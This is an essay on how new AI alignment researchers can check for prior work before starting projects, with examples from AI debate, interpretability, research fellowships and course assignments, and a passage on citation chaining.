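# Teaching literature-search habits to new alignment researchers

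## What is a prior-work check, and what happens without one?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that act as people intend and do no serious harm, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. The field is young and grew up partly outside universities, and its literature is scattered. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to gather it in one place in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They counted 707 papers on arXiv, a server where computer scientists post papers before or instead of peer review; 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site; 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites; 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews; and 372 full-length manuscripts that had never been on arXiv. Theory tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so a person who searches only one of the two gets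 an incomplete picture, skewed towards either theory or applied work.

Those counts are four years old, but researchers still publish this way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a 2025 Alignment Forum post. AI companies also publish on their own sites. Anthropic, for example, has released much of its work on the insides of language models as a series of web articles. Some findings hardly reach the public. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a branch of the field that until mid-2023 shared most of its results on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invite-only workshops.

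Newcomers often enter through short fellowships and online courses. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship that began in 2021, has become a main way into the study of model internals for people from outside machine learning, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Many of these people have no doctorate. Doctoral students pick up the older literature almost by accident, because supervisors remember it, examiners ask about it, and reviewers complain when it is missing. A fellow with a few months to finish a project gets much less of this. Popular tutorials don't make up for it, since their reading lists on language models often start with work from 2021 or 2022, about five years after academics began publishing on the same questions.

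### A search that ends in a decision

A prior-work check is a time-limited search, done before committing to a project, for work that already answers the research question or changes how it should be asked. The searcher decides beforehand how long to spend, such as a day or two, and stops when that time is up.

A prior-work check is much smaller than a systematic review of the kind medical researchers write, and it produces a decision about a project rather than a written review. A systematic review aims to find every relevant study, follows a protocol set in advance, and can occupy a team for months. A prior-work check also differs from general reading, which has no particular question behind it. People learn what researchers in a field care about and what terms they use from general reading, but someone can read for a year without finding out whether anybody has already run the experiment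 they have in mind.

Recall and precision measure how well a search does. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds. Precision is the share of the papers it returns that are relevant. Suppose 20 relevant papers exist, and a search returns 50 papers, of which 10 are relevant. Recall is 10/20, or 50%, and precision is 10/50, or 20%. The searcher notices the low precision right away because 40 of the abstracts are irrelevant, but can't tell from the results that the search missed 10 relevant papers.

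A prior-work check can succeed even if the search finds only a fairly small share of the relevant papers, since one good paper usually leads to others. If five relevant papers exist and a search has an independent 30% chance of finding each, the chance of missing all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. This estimate is too low if the chances aren't independent. If all five papers come from a field with its own word for the subject, a query will tend to find all of them or none, and the chance of missing everything rises towards 70%.

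Kirchner and colleagues ran into the recall problem too. They had built their arXiv collection by extending an older list by hand, and it showed a sharp drop in papers after 2019, while the forum kept growing. They suspected that they had missed papers, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers, ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added 4,621 articles. It is uncertain how many of these belong, because on test data the classifier ranked a random alignment paper above a random paper from the comparison set about three times in four. The comparison set consisted of papers that alignment researchers had cited but that were not alignment papers themselves. The classifier therefore learned to reject the outside literature, so although it can spot new alignment papers, it can't be used to find relevant work from other fields, such as what logicians wrote in 1997.

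A prior-work check sometimes shows that the work is already done, and the newcomer can then build on it, try to replicate it or pick something else. More often, the work is partly done. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, but left open how to do this when the process under dispute involves chance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) then presented protocols that cover such cases. A newcomer who had read only the 2018 paper could have set out in 2024 to solve a problem that already had a solution, though perhaps not a final one.

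The work may also exist under another name. Newcomers find this outcome the hardest to reach, and most of the examples below concern it. Or the question may appear to be open, though an empty result depends partly on how the search was done. A finding that a question is open can also go out of date. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, could write that researchers had mostly neglected the theory of AI debate, but a newcomer who repeated that today would be wrong.

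### Where checks go wrong

Sometimes nobody searches for prior work. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, wrote a critical blog series called the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", which he later discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). He wrote that he had often heard people in AI safety advise junior researchers to dive into projects rather than focus much on reading the literature. Casper granted that the advice has some merit, since nothing replaces the experience of doing a project. But a beginner who takes it literally may repeat finished work, which mentors such as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind warn against.

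Other people search with the wrong terms because the group that did the work uses different ones. Their search returns nothing, or mostly papers they already know. Sometimes the right paper turns up but the searcher passes over it, for example, because the title mentions legal reasoning, the examples are unfamiliar, and nothing in the abstract is about AI safety. Some searchers recognize that a paper matters, but only add it to their citations and run the experiment exactly as planned.

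These failures need different remedies. Telling people to search helps those who were not searching, but it does little for someone who does not know the other field's term and nothing for someone who opened the paper and then closed it. Each failure tends to leave the relevant paper out of the reference list, so a reader of the finished work can seldom tell which one occurred.

### Debate without the argumentation literature

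The gap is easiest to see in *AI safety via debate*, because the paper is influential and its reference list is short. Irving and colleagues propose a game for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The scheme depends on the claim, which the paper states separately, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

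They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, an algorithm H replaces the human judge and runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies evidence x and H only checks it, H can settle any question q of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", which is the class NP. With an opponent, the question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts for every possible reply y. Each extra turn adds another layer, and with a polynomial number of turns the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable in a polynomial amount of memory. A weak judge can thus, in principle, supervise very strong debaters. They also tried a toy version in which two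 players revealed pixels from images of handwritten digits to a classifier that could not see the rest. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six that the debaters picked.

By 2018, other AI researchers had been studying formal arguments between software agents for about two decades. In an argumentation dialogue, each agent makes claims from its own store of knowledge. A protocol sets which moves are legal (asserting, challenging, inquiring, conceding), who may make them and what they may reply to. Other rules determine when the dialogue ends and which claims stand. Researchers including Trevor Bench-Capon, Paul Dunne, Henry Prakken and Francesca Toni treated persuasion, negotiation and deliberation as separate kinds of dialogue, and studied which strategies lead to sound inferences or to agents accepting true claims.

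Irving and colleagues cite none of it in their 33 references, yet they faced questions of this type. They answered them with protocol rules in plain English. A debater may not change position halfway, because switching counts as admitting defeat. A debater doesn't have to answer every point the opponent makes, since refuting one is enough. If neither side knows the answer, a debater may admit ignorance but has to argue successfully that the ignorance is justified.

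The paper partly shows how the gap arose. They write that they came upon debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier alignment proposal in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for an AI system. Their references lean towards machine learning, with several on game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. They cite a single textbook for the complexity theory and an episode of the radio programme Radiolab for the conventions of competitive debating. Seven references concern the psychology of reasoning, mostly belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. The acknowledgements thank two people for conversations about this, so quite possibly somebody they knew pointed them to that literature. They did not cite another outside literature that was closer to the subject, and it is impossible to tell from the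 paper whether they never looked for it or looked and failed to find it.

The effect of the omission is less clear. Eighteen months later, Kovařík and Carey wrote a mathematical model of debate in which the designer chooses, among other things, a language, a stopping condition and an "argumentation protocol". The protocol is a function that takes the question, the two answers and everything said so far, and returns the statements a debater may make next. In a simplified version, where each statement reveals one feature of the world, they proved that a debate of N rounds always leads to the truth if the answer depends on at most N features. An argumentation researcher would have found the protocol familiar and might have supplied it in 2018.

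The later advances, however, came from complexity theory. In the original scheme, the honest debater might need to simulate an exponential number of steps. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced this to a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially more steps. Nothing in the dialogue-game tradition obviously provides that result. The citations are missing, but it is only a suspicion that work was wasted, because critics of the omission have not named a theorem about AI debate that somebody in argumentation had already proved.

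### Three more topics, and an objection

The debate example comes from a 2024 forum post in which an industry researcher compared four alignment topics with the closest academic AI research. The researcher concluded that alignment preprints often fail to mention highly relevant peer-reviewed work that uses different terminology.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, is related to formal verification. Verification researchers translate a network into logical formulas and then prove statements such as "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that one". These proofs provide guarantees, whereas interpretability usually relies on samples and heuristics. The standard complaint is that the proofs do not scale to large models. The critic replied that current tools can check properties of networks with hundreds of millions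 of parameters in seconds, but the support for this was a personal communication, which is weak evidence.

Value alignment, which includes training models on human ratings, overlaps with computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a single decision. Alignment researchers had at least noticed this overlap. The critic's example, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, borrows some insights from social choice, then sets the field aside as inadequate and leaves out established work on reasoning with preferences. If that reading is fair, the researchers knew about the literature but didn't use it, so better searching would not have helped.

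Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and with people, did well in the comparison. Its agenda-setting preprint reviews game theory, negotiation, interaction protocols and multi-agent planning, then explains why agents that learn make the old questions worth reopening. The critic's only suggestion was to look at algorithmic fairness. This example shows that people in and around alignment can check prior work properly. The comparison is informal, though. Its author called it quick scouting and chose the topics by hand.

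One commenter objected that the post sometimes read like asking why a paper on human psychology had not cited a paper on mouse psychology. In the commenter's view, people who study humans should know that research on mice exists, and perhaps a few highlights, but they need not discuss it in every paper. Similarly, researchers writing about deep neural networks can leave out the interpretability of decision trees. The author replied that researchers were not expected to cite everything generally relevant, only to browse the literature quickly, at least by similar keywords, for work that looks closely related.

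Both are right about their own point, but the reply is the one relevant to newcomers, because a check is about looking for earlier work rather than citing it. The commenter had not known about argumentation games before reading the post and was glad to learn of them. The recommended browse is only a partial answer. Somebody who typed "argument", "dialogue" and "agents" into a search engine in 2018 would probably have found the dialogue literature, since those words come naturally to anyone thinking about debate. In other cases, the right search terms are harder to guess.

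### Interpretability, twice

By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of what neural language models had learned about language. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and their field's main conference opened a track for the subject in 2020. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the name in 2020 to distinguish his approach, tracing circuits of connected neurons, from the then dominant method of highlighting the pixels that most affected a classification. This was a real departure in vision research, but in 2021 the researchers pursuing it turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the goals and methods of this work directly continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

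NLP researchers and the newer alignment researchers did not read each other's work. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, drawn by worries about catastrophic risk, and they rarely published in academic venues. Many NLP researchers did not know that a community was growing on forums and chat servers. Even a careful check of conference proceedings by an NLP researcher would have missed that community, so alignment researchers were not solely at fault.

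Some consequences of skipping a prior-work check are small, such as crediting a technique to the wrong paper. Activation patching copies a network's internal activity from one run into another to see which components cause a given behaviour. A popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a paper of that year on editing models, but two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. A newcomer who trusted the guide would have started reading with the 2022 paper instead of the work from two years earlier.

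The history of probing is a more serious example. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activity to test whether it contains some piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word. By 2019, NLP researchers had noticed that with poor experimental design, many probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so a successful probe might reveal very little about the model. They went on to develop baselines, simpler probes and causal tests. Recent work in mechanistic interpretability again uses linear probes, along with sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into many separate features. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that this work inherits many of the old criticisms. Someone who never finds the earlier papers loses a claim to originality and also doesn't learn the ways in which the method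 misleads people. The second half of the definition, about changing how the question should be asked, is meant to catch this second problem.

Researchers in the older group complained in public. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work on its topic, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas remarked that it was once again the time of year for reinventing probing. These complaints deserve a little skepticism because they came from people who felt that others had overlooked their field, and Saphra and Wiegreffe had themselves published in it. But anyone can check the dates of the papers.

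Casper's complaint came from inside the safety community, and his main example concerns terminology. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability write about "polysemanticity", when a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and "superposition", when a network packs more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions. Casper found that very similar problems had been studied as "entanglement" since at least 2012, and that a 1989 paper described a related idea called "distributed coding". The terms "polysemous" and "superposition" had also appeared in a 2016 paper on word embeddings. Counting "bottlenecking", he listed five terms for what he considered roughly one family of ideas, and said he did not care to look for more. The influential posts of 2017 and 2020 made little use of the entanglement literature, though their authors seem to have known about it, and a 2022 follow-up covered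 it much better.

A quick keyword search probably wouldn't have helped here, because a newcomer who searches for "superposition" won't come across "disentangled representations" by chance.

Readers pushed back on Casper too. One thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of his parallels, such as the one between interpreting a network and automatically writing a program that does the same job. Others argued that restating old ideas in new terms is useful in itself. Posting as scasper, he accepted that reframing can be productive but did not think this excused a case where, in his view, separate terms had produced "generational confusion and insularity". His other replies suggest a reasonable test, which is whether the new terms keep people from finding useful work. He said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him in his own research, and that the entanglement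 researchers had produced useful methods for building networks that are easier to interpret from the start, while the safety community had not. If he is right, people who could have used those methods missed them because they did not know what to search for.

Relations have improved since. Saphra and Wiegreffe saw academics from the older group speaking at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and mechanistic researchers submitting to general machine learning conferences, though not yet to specialist NLP ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety organisations and universities including Harvard and MIT. Joint authorship makes it more likely that someone on the team will recognise an old idea.

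### How often does this happen?

Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers repeat earlier work. The forum comparison covers four topics that one person selected, Casper gives a handful of examples, and Saphra and Wiegreffe offer a history with quotations. All of them wrote because they had found something to complain about, and people who find a reference list complete do not usually write a post about it. The closest figure comes from a 2022 survey of interpretability that Casper co-wrote, in which only four of the 21 subsections on methods and findings drew in significant part on work from the AI safety community. This shows how much of the subject lay outside the community, but does not measure how much of that work the community repeated.

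To measure properly how often alignment projects repeat earlier work, someone would have to take a random sample of projects, including abandoned ones, and ask specialists in the neighbouring fields whether anyone had done each one before. The specialists would disagree about what counts as the same work. Counting missing citations would be easier but wouldn't measure repetition, since people sometimes leave out papers they know well or cite papers whose results they then repeat.

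Even without knowing how often projects repeat earlier work, we can estimate how common repeats would have to be for a check to save more time than it takes. Suppose a ten-week project takes 400 hours and a check takes eight. Suppose also that a project that repeats earlier work wastes half its time, with the other half being useful practice, and that the check catches half of these repeats. The expected saving is then the duplication rate times 0.5 times 200 hours, which exceeds eight hours if more than 8% of projects are repeats. These numbers are invented, and the result is most sensitive to the share of repeats the check catches, which also varies most between searchers. If the check catches only one repeat in ten, which is plausible when the earlier work goes by another name, the break-even rate rises to 40%.

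## What do training programmes and mentors ask newcomers to do?

How many repeats a check catches depends on who does the search, and newcomers who learn to search mostly learn from a fellowship, a course or a mentor. Three programmes have published forms or grading criteria for participants: MATS, BlueDot Impact (which runs free online courses) and AI Safety Camp (a part-time online research programme). All three ask how a project would make AI safer. Their published documents do not explicitly require a search for earlier work, though at least one prominent MATS mentor does.

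### MATS and the research plan

MATS staff regard reviewing the literature as a research skill. In 2023 they described their training as a "T-model". The bar of the T was breadth, which covered literature reviews, a "toolbox" of knowledge and the ability to spot gaps. The stem was depth, which covered testable hypotheses and the skills to carry out one project. They added epistemology, which covered habits of reasoning such as identifying the threat that a piece of research should address.

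MATS left out literature reviewing when it measured breadth. In the winter 2023–24 programme, staff asked fellows (then called scholars) to rate their understanding of the agendas of major alignment organisations. The top score described someone who could talk to a researcher at any of these organisations and come across as fluent in its agenda. A fellow could have reached that score without ever searching for a paper or knowing any work from outside alignment. The average rating rose by 1.93 points out of 10 over the programme.

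That winter, scholars had seven weekly strategy discussions on topics such as how hard alignment is and what AI companies are doing. Staff also ran workshops on sharpening research ideas, theories of change, burnout, conference preparation and working with language models, but listed none on searching the literature.

The main written assignment is a research plan. MATS staff asked the summer 2024 cohort for two to five pages and estimated that the work would take five to eight hours, about as long as a modest prior-work check (*Research Plan*, 2024). Fellows had to name a plausible threat from advanced AI, explain how their project might reduce it, and list their planned activities and outputs. Graders could give up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change (the account of how the research would lead to less risk) and 40 for the activities and outputs. The instructions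 mentioned literature reviews once, as an example of an activity a fellow might plan, alongside training runs and mathematical proofs.

The criterion closest to a prior-work check was neglectedness, one of three under the threat model and so worth about seven points if the three counted equally. But a neglected project can still repeat old work, because neglectedness is about how many people work on a problem now, while a prior-work check also covers answers from people who have since moved on. In early 2018 hardly anyone was studying debate as a way to supervise AI, so a fellow who proposed it could have earned full marks for neglectedness while knowing nothing about two decades of research on argumentation dialogues.

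This emphasis comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's grant application, which MATS used as a model for the plan because many fellows later apply to that fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation, another funder listed in the same document, is stricter. It wants proposals to compare the planned work with other approaches and previous research, so a fellow applying there would have to add a comparison that the MATS plan did not require.

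MATS could easily add such a comparison to the plan, but it would come late. In 2026 MATS still describes the plan as something fellows traditionally submit midway through a programme of 10 to 12 weeks, which is after 200 to 240 hours of work at 40 hours a week. The grades are also a weak guide to the fellows' work, since MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports only weak links between plan scores and mentors' ratings.

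Most fellows also have a research manager, a staff member who meets them weekly to help them plan and deal with obstacles. When MATS first tried this in autumn 2023, the manager asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power it needed and whether they had feedback for the mentor. A question about the closest existing paper would fit easily into these meetings, though some managers might have had trouble judging the answer. After the next programme, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience.

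Mentors often choose the project or at least narrow the choice. Some MATS mentors assign a direction, some offer several projects, and others aim to agree on a topic with the fellow by the second week. In one large group, dozens of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences.

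This probably prevents a lot of repeated work, because a senior researcher who pitches a project tends to know what colleagues have done. But the fellow relies on the mentor's check without seeing how it was done or whether it covered work outside alignment, and gets no practice in searching the literature. The trial week would be a good time to practise, since fellows are comparing several projects and have not committed to any. One of the five days would be enough for a short check on the two or three projects they like best.

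### BlueDot stops asking for novelty

In BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants spend 25 hours on a project. They meet weekly with about eight peers and an AI safety expert, who helps debug their approach and tells them whether their ideas for extending a paper make sense. They finish by publishing a blog post and a thread on X.

For software engineers who have taken its technical course, BlueDot suggests fixing open issues in research software, repairing a paper's code so that others can run it, or replicating and extending a published result. It advises those who choose replication to reproduce a single finding and make a small change, without worrying too much about making a novel contribution, because good research taste takes months to develop.

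Starting from a published paper removes much of the need for a search, because the participant already knows one very close piece of earlier work and is repeating it on purpose. Only the participant's tweak to the paper can duplicate other work by accident. This could easily happen with a popular paper, since many readers will think of the same small change. Spending half an hour looking through later papers that cite the original should catch some of these cases.

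The required reading for choosing a project in BlueDot's *Unit 1* takes ten minutes and consists of the advice above, a list of 30-hour projects and a "shallow review" of technical AI safety. Optional readings include research agendas and project proposals from organisations in the field. A newcomer learns from these what other people would like to see done, which is a sensible starting point for a 25-hour project. However, one reader objected that each candidate paper takes time to read and understand, so choosing one could use up a significant part of the week.

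In 2024 BlueDot asked for more originality. Participants in its AI Alignment course had about 20 hours for a project, and a panel of experts judged the results. Jones (2024), in *AI alignment project evaluation criteria*, set out five-point scales for clarity, relevance and quality. A project that showed reasonable effort and understanding but lacked novelty or depth of insight got two points for quality. To get three, it needed a novel approach or insight, even a modest one. Full marks for relevance went to projects that explained how they filled a gap in existing work or had a strong theory of change.

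Because of that "or", a participant with a good theory of change didn't have to show any gap. Participants also earned no points for showing how they knew that an approach was new. Somebody who spent eight of the 20 hours checking would have had 12 left for the research and received no extra points, while somebody who simply claimed novelty would often have gone unchallenged. The judges could catch repeats of papers they knew, but they had no particular reason to know about work outside the field.

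The rubric and the sprint belong to different courses, so BlueDot may not have changed its mind. The sprint's advice seems better for a project of 20 to 25 hours. If participants have almost no time to look for earlier work, asking them to be original mostly encourages them to claim that their work is new. An honest replication avoids this problem, although a careful replication without new insight might have scored only two for quality on the 2024 scale.

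### AI Safety Camp and the project lead

At AI Safety Camp, the project lead needs to check for earlier work, because the lead proposes a topic before the rest of the team joins. The camp's template has space for the motivation, project steps, a backup plan, the expected output, possible harms and the skills that team members need. It has no related-work section. The closest is an acknowledgements section, where applicants say whether any specific writing or person has been a major influence.

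*Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, the call for the 2025 round, tells applicants to cite anyone whose idea they have used. Applicants can only credit work they know about, so someone who independently reinvents a method from another field can follow the rule without citing the earlier work.

Some applicants go further than the template. One proposal about finding rare, dangerous behaviour in AI agents has a short related-work section, which names a method the project will build on and others it will borrow from. This is useful to prospective team members, but listing these methods is different from checking whether anyone has already combined them.

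The organisers comment on proposals and ask former project leads and a few other trusted people for feedback, so applicants benefit from other people's memory of earlier work. If everyone misses that a project repeats earlier work, the team can waste a lot of time. According to the 2026 edition of the *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, teams work on pre-selected projects from January to April. In earlier rounds, a typical team had four people and the minimum commitment was five hours a week each. Over 13 weeks, such a team would spend 260 hours on its topic, whether or not one of them had checked it for earlier work.

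### A university course that grades the search

Universities routinely mark literature reviews. TU Delft's *Grading Criteria for Project Plan* has a separate row for them. Students without a review get the lowest mark, and those whose review hardly relates to the research goal get a slightly higher one. The highest mark goes to a review that clearly shows the project's relevance and connects it to the goal. Students there can't make up for a missing review with a good theory of change, whereas MATS fellows could in 2024.

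CS197, a computer science research course at Stanford University, gives students much more detailed instructions. Teams carry out a project over one academic quarter. Their second assignment, which Stanford's *Project* page sets for week three, is a related-work section of 600 to 700 words with at least 15 citations. The section compares the closest papers with the planned project, and a fellow could write a similar one.

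The staff give each team a "nearest neighbour", the existing paper closest to its project. Students read it in depth and must be able to say in their own words how their project differs and why the difference matters. They then pick the five most relevant papers it cites and skim them, since they only need to work out each paper's problem, assumption and main insight. Next they follow citations in both directions and search for phrases they have picked up. They stop when another paper adds very little to what they know, which the staff expect after about 15 papers.

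Students next write each paper on a sticky note and arrange the notes on a wall with related papers close together. Each cluster becomes a paragraph covering about five papers. The team ends by describing an assumption that the earlier papers share and how the new project reverses it, which the course calls a "bit flip". In the staff's invented example, earlier researchers all tried to prove that a program would work correctly, while the new project runs several copies of the program and compares their outputs instead.

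The staff grade the result on completeness, synthesis, clarity and the bit flip. Completeness means covering all the most relevant ideas in the literature, which is close to recall. To grade it, the marker must already know the literature, which is realistic when the staff chose the nearest neighbour themselves. MATS alumni or a BlueDot panel could grade completeness for a project on, say, sparse autoencoders, but they would struggle with a project whose nearest neighbour was in legal reasoning.

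Newcomers to alignment could copy most of this assignment. The 15-paper limit lets them stop, and having to write a comparison makes it hard to cite a relevant paper and otherwise ignore it. The hardest part is the first step, finding the most closely related paper. If someone gives them the wrong one, or they pick it from the only field they know, they may feel finished after 15 papers while missing an entire literature.

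The assignment is also not designed to stop a project. Teams have already chosen one, and their marks depend on explaining how it differs from existing work, so they will nearly always find some difference. To use the assignment as a prior-work check, fellows would need a final question, such as what findings would have made them drop the project or change the experiment.

### Read, think or build first?

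People who agree that newcomers should check prior work disagree about when they should do it. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has supervised about 60 fellows at MATS, wants newcomers to start building early. As of September 2025, he advises spending at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics. In that month, newcomers write a small language model from scratch, learn a few core techniques and read some papers. He warns against reading for months before writing any code, a habit he sees in academic types.

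For the next two to four weeks, Nanda has newcomers do throwaway projects of one to five days each. He asks them to spend at least an hour afterwards reviewing what went wrong, and not to worry about novelty, because the only aim is to learn. Newcomers then move on to full projects, which he divides into sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, he advises dropping the idea unless it looks very promising.

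Nanda becomes strict about checking earlier work once newcomers start full projects. He considers unknowingly repeating others' work a common mistake in mechanistic interpretability, and thinks newcomers have much less excuse for it now that language models can help with literature reviews. He does not object to repeating a study on purpose, for example to test whether its result holds up.

His argument depends on how quickly people get feedback. A bug in code may show up in seconds, while a bad choice of topic can take months to notice, so he thinks people should practise the fast skills first and borrow topics from a mentor or a paper in the meantime. He also thinks a project gives reading a direction, since people notice what they don't know. Both points are persuasive for mechanistic interpretability, where a beginner can run a useful experiment cheaply in an afternoon. They are weaker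 for theoretical work, or for studies that need hundreds of human participants.

People who spend a month on basics also learn one field's vocabulary. When Nanda trained candidates for his MATS group in winter 2023–24, their reading groups covered four papers, all from mechanistic interpretability and published between 2021 and 2023. Someone with that background would know to search for "superposition" but probably not for "entanglement", so they might miss the older work even if they did the check at the right time.

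Nanda gives another reason to survey the field before starting a full project, besides avoiding repetition. He thinks some lines of work are fads, popular for a year or so until researchers run into their limits and leave. People who are catching up by reading may join just as the experts lose interest. In 2025 he counted small refinements of sparse autoencoders among these fads. A newcomer who searched for that topic would have found plenty of recent papers and might well have been encouraged. So it is worth finding out what researchers now think of a line of work, as well as whether someone has already run a particular experiment.

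Others in alignment tell newcomers to do some thinking before they read much, and suggest writing down naive hypotheses early. In their experience, many people come up with certain kinds of new ideas more easily when they haven't read everything, because other people's framings are hard to ignore once you have learned them. They also believe that a newcomer can get close to the frontier of alignment in six months to a year, and that years of mathematics and computer science courses are often a detour.

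Some readers disputed this. One said that new ideas, especially in new fields, have tended to come from people who spent years acquiring a broad and deep education. The same reader pointed out that nobody is close to solving alignment, so we can't yet tell whether the quick route produces people who can solve it or merely people who resemble today's researchers. Another reader thought that transformative AI might be only two or three years away, in which case two years of preparation would use up most of the time available. The disagreement was partly about how long the field has left, which evidence about learning can't settle.

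Neither side measured anything, but newcomers can easily think first and still check the literature. Writing down an idea takes an afternoon. If they then search before starting months of work, they get whatever benefit there is in a fresh start and still find out about earlier papers. This only goes wrong if they treat thinking first as a reason to skip the search.

The Stanford staff put the literature first. They define research as a novel contribution, and in both CS197 and its sister course CS197C, which uses Stanford's *Project Proposal* assignment, they argue that nobody can make a case for novelty without knowing what ideas already exist. Within alignment, Stephen Casper leans the same way in his complaint about the advice to dive into projects. He was a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24, so two fellows in that cohort could have heard quite different advice.

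Much of the disagreement with Nanda comes from different ideas of what a project is for. A project that repeats an existing result is mostly wasted if the purpose is to produce a new one. But if the purpose is practice, repeating a result may be worth nearly as much as original work, with the advantage that the beginner can compare their answer with the published one.

### A two-day project and a four-month one

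The table extends the earlier rough break-even estimate to projects of other lengths, to show how much length matters. A repeat still wastes half the project's time, and the thorough eight-hour check still catches half of all repeats. The new column is for a quick check, which takes an hour and catches a quarter of repeats. The inputs are guesses, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Project | Working hours | Eight-hour check | One-hour check |
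|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 16 | never pays | 50% |
| BlueDot sprint | 25 | never pays | 32% |
| Twelve-week fellowship | 480 | 7% | 1.7% |
| Four months | 680 | 5% | 1.2% |

Nanda is right about two-day projects. The thorough check would take half the time, and it wouldn't save more time than it takes even if every project were a repeat. Even the quick check is hard to justify, particularly since half is too high an estimate of the waste for a practice project. The Stanford assignment would be far too much work for a project this short.

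The BlueDot sprint is slightly different, because participants publish what they did. They need very little searching if they describe their work as a replication, but if they describe it as a discovery, they owe readers at least the one-hour check. This holds even if the check wouldn't save them time, since a false claim of novelty also wastes other people's time.

A four-month project clearly justifies a check. A quick check saves as much time as it takes if slightly more than one project in a hundred is a repeat. The extra seven hours for a thorough check are harder to justify. They are assumed to catch only another quarter of the repeats, so they save as much time as they take only if about 8% of projects are repeats. These estimates leave out the baselines and warnings that earlier papers supply, which may be worth more than seven hours on a long project.

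The thorough check need not come on the first morning, because many ideas fail for other reasons within days and the time spent checking them is wasted. Suppose the check takes eight hours and one idea in five survives its first trial. Checking every idea first then wastes eight hours on four ideas out of five, an average of 6.4 hours per idea. Trying ideas first wastes the length of the trial on each repeat that the check would have caught. With a two-day trial, checking first is worthwhile only if at least 80% of ideas are repeats. With a two-week trial, that threshold falls to 16%.

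A newcomer in an experimental field could therefore spend an hour searching the literature, try the idea for a couple of days, and then check the literature thoroughly before spending more than another week on it. This is close to Nanda's advice for full projects and meets the Stanford staff's demand that people know the literature before they commit. On a MATS timetable, the thorough check would fall in the first or second week, about a month before the research plan is due.

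In theoretical work, the people who say to read first have the better case, because there may be no informative two-day trial. A newcomer who wants to prove something about debate between AI systems can spend two weeks just setting up definitions they could have taken from an earlier paper.

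## How does citation chaining work, and what can it not reach?

A newcomer looking for those earlier definitions usually starts with one relevant paper. Citation chaining means following citations from that paper, backward to the papers it cites and forward to the later papers that cite it. The searcher doesn't have to guess what other people call the subject, because the citations already link the papers. But the method only finds papers connected to the first one by a chain of citations.

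The Stanford assignment includes a light version of citation chaining. Software engineering researchers, who call the method "snowballing", have written much more detailed instructions. *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies* (Wohlin, 2014) sets out a procedure for systematic reviews and tries it on a question that two other teams had already answered with database searches.

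### The procedure

The searcher first builds a starting set by searching Google Scholar for words from the research question and a few synonyms, then keeping the papers that clearly belong. Wohlin prefers Google Scholar to a publisher's own database, which would favour that publisher's papers. He wants the set to cover several authors, years and publishers, with papers from every community that may have worked on the question. A broad topic needs a larger set than a narrow one. If the search returns far too many papers, he suggests picking relevant, highly cited ones.

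Next, the searcher works backward by checking each paper's reference list. They skip entries that are the wrong type of publication or that they have already seen, and judge the rest first by title, venue and authors. If they are still unsure about an entry, reading the passage that cites it often settles the matter. Only then is it worth fetching the cited paper and reading the abstract, followed by the relevant parts of the full text.

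Searching forward works in much the same way. Google Scholar lists the papers that cite a given one, and the searcher screens them by title and then by abstract. The useful passage is where the newer paper cites the known one. Other papers it cites for similar reasons are good candidates too.

The searcher repeats both steps with the papers that were kept, and stops when a full round adds no new papers. Wohlin then suggests writing to the papers' authors, especially the most active ones, and resuming the search if they name something new.

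He also insists that searchers decide whether a paper belongs before chaining from it, because a searcher who rejects it later has to go back and remove whatever came through it. This matters in a published review, whose readers need to be able to trace how each paper got in. Someone doing a prior-work check can ignore the rule, because a useful paper is still useful if it was found through an irrelevant one.

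### How fast the returns fall

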